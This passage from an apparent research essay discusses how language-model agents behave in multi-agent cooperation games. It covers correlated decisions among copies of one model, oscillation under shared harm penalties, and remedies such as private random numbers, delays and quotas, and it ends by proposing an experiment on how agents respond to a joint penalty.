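|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
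| Enough contributors to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Selfish prompts dominated all three games in the larger groups. In the public-goods game, this happened because a contribution costs 1, doubles in value and is then shared equally, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The collapse in that game is therefore evidence about diluted incentives and has little bearing on overshooting. Charging each agent an equal share of the harm dilutes incentives in the same way, and a full shared penalty avoids this problem.

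The problem in the disaster game is closer to overshooting. Only half of the group needs to contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Groups with only cooperative strategies contributed too much, and welfare was highest when about half of the strategies were cooperative. A group of cooperative agents can therefore still fail if the task requires its members to act differently from one another.

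### Why copies act like one large agent

Independent agents make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Suppose each of 16 agents misjudges the harm and moves its activity one unit up or down. Total activity typically shifts by about four units if their mistakes are independent, but by 16 if the agents are copies that misread the same signal in the same way. The group's effective step is then much larger than expected from any one agent's step, and the largest safe step shrinks as agents are added even without shared mistakes.

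*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that copies of a model can act in unison. Four agents, each a separate call to the same model, decided whether to participate in a task. The goal was for a third of the group to participate, and the group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that did. This is closer to a shared penalty than the bar problem is, because all four agents share the loss whether or not they participate.

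Each prompt contained a long random number as an irrelevant identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated it as a random draw and participated if it was in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had its own identifier, the average loss was 0.041 to 0.051, slightly below the 0.056 expected from independent coin tosses. When all four agents shared one identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, and the average loss rose to 0.21 and 0.19. Each agent still participated about a third of the time, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the problem.

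This could defeat a remedy for oscillation that relies on agents revising at random. In the main example, suppose all four agents work at 2.5, so that total activity is 0.4 too high, and each moves to its best response with 40% probability. If they decide independently, they cut the total by 0.4 on average, which matches the excess. If they are copies that decide from the same cue, either they all stay put or they all move and cut the total by 1.0. Each time they move, the error changes sign and grows by half. Random revision then slows the oscillation but does not make it die out.

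Telling the agents to choose independently helped only partly. With that instruction, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous when the agents shared an identifier. Private random numbers worked much better. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number, all three models they tested participated exactly when the number was below one third, in all 768 answers. Each agent made only one decision in these tests, so the experiment shows that agents' choices can be correlated but doesn't show how they adapt.

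Using different models is a less dependable remedy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that agents' errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model and 0.40 between different models. N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 and ten different models about 2.2. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that different language models agree with one another more than people do, and that pairs of models that agree more by default also agree more when the task is to diverge. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Buying from several suppliers therefore does not ensure that agents will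 respond differently.

The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls it "correlated decision-making at scale", in which agents react to the same public signal and make the same choice at once, without communicating. It notes that other firms probably use the same few commercial models, and that a firm cannot check this unless a shared agreement requires disclosure. For shared resources it recommends prices, quotas or rationing, and automatic limits if total use becomes too high.

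To dampen feedback loops, the framework also recommends a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its action. The effect depends on what the agents do during the delay. If each agent waits to see the effect of its last action before deciding again, the delay only slows them down. If they keep deciding while earlier actions are pending, the delay lowers the largest stable step, just as late harm readings do.

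### The missing experiment

None of these experiments explicitly penalizes language-model agents for the harm they jointly cause and then lets them adapt to the penalty over many rounds. No published study appears to do this, although several come close.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) has the most relevant result on oscillation. Simulated travellers chose daily between a free road and a faster toll road. In two versions where a language model made the decisions, the share of travellers on each road oscillated throughout the 30 simulated days. Each traveller paid only its own toll, and the published chart shows only one run of each version. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a bar game with an explicit loss of 2 for overcrowding, but the loss applies only to agents at the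 bar and doesn't grow with the size of the crowd.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) taxes agents for their effects on others. The tax moved the calculated equilibrium towards a mixed economy of farming and fishing, but the calculation doesn't show whether agents would reach that equilibrium. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could fine one another for contributing too little. Allowing fines raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, so results from people may not apply to language models.

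The game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint harm. Six agents with 40 units each contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, expected payoffs are highest if nobody contributes. When p is above one half, they are highest if the group exactly meets the target. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive risk, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk. Several could identify the choice with the higher average payoff, but their contributions hardly changed. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then moved from low contributions at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

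If agents responded only weakly to a harm penalty, they would probably not overshoot, but raising the penalty weight would also do little to reduce the harm. Stable behavior would therefore not be evidence that the penalty worked. An experiment would have to measure both how strongly the agents respond and whether their behavior settles.

Researchers could start by describing the main example to a single agent, telling it the others' total activity S, and recording its choice for different values of S. The exact best response falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of S, which makes four agents cycle when they choose simultaneously. If a model's choice fell by only 0.2 per unit, five copies should settle near an equilibrium, but seven should not. Researchers could then run both groups to test this prediction and see whether agents that can read the record of past rounds notice the swings and stop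 them.
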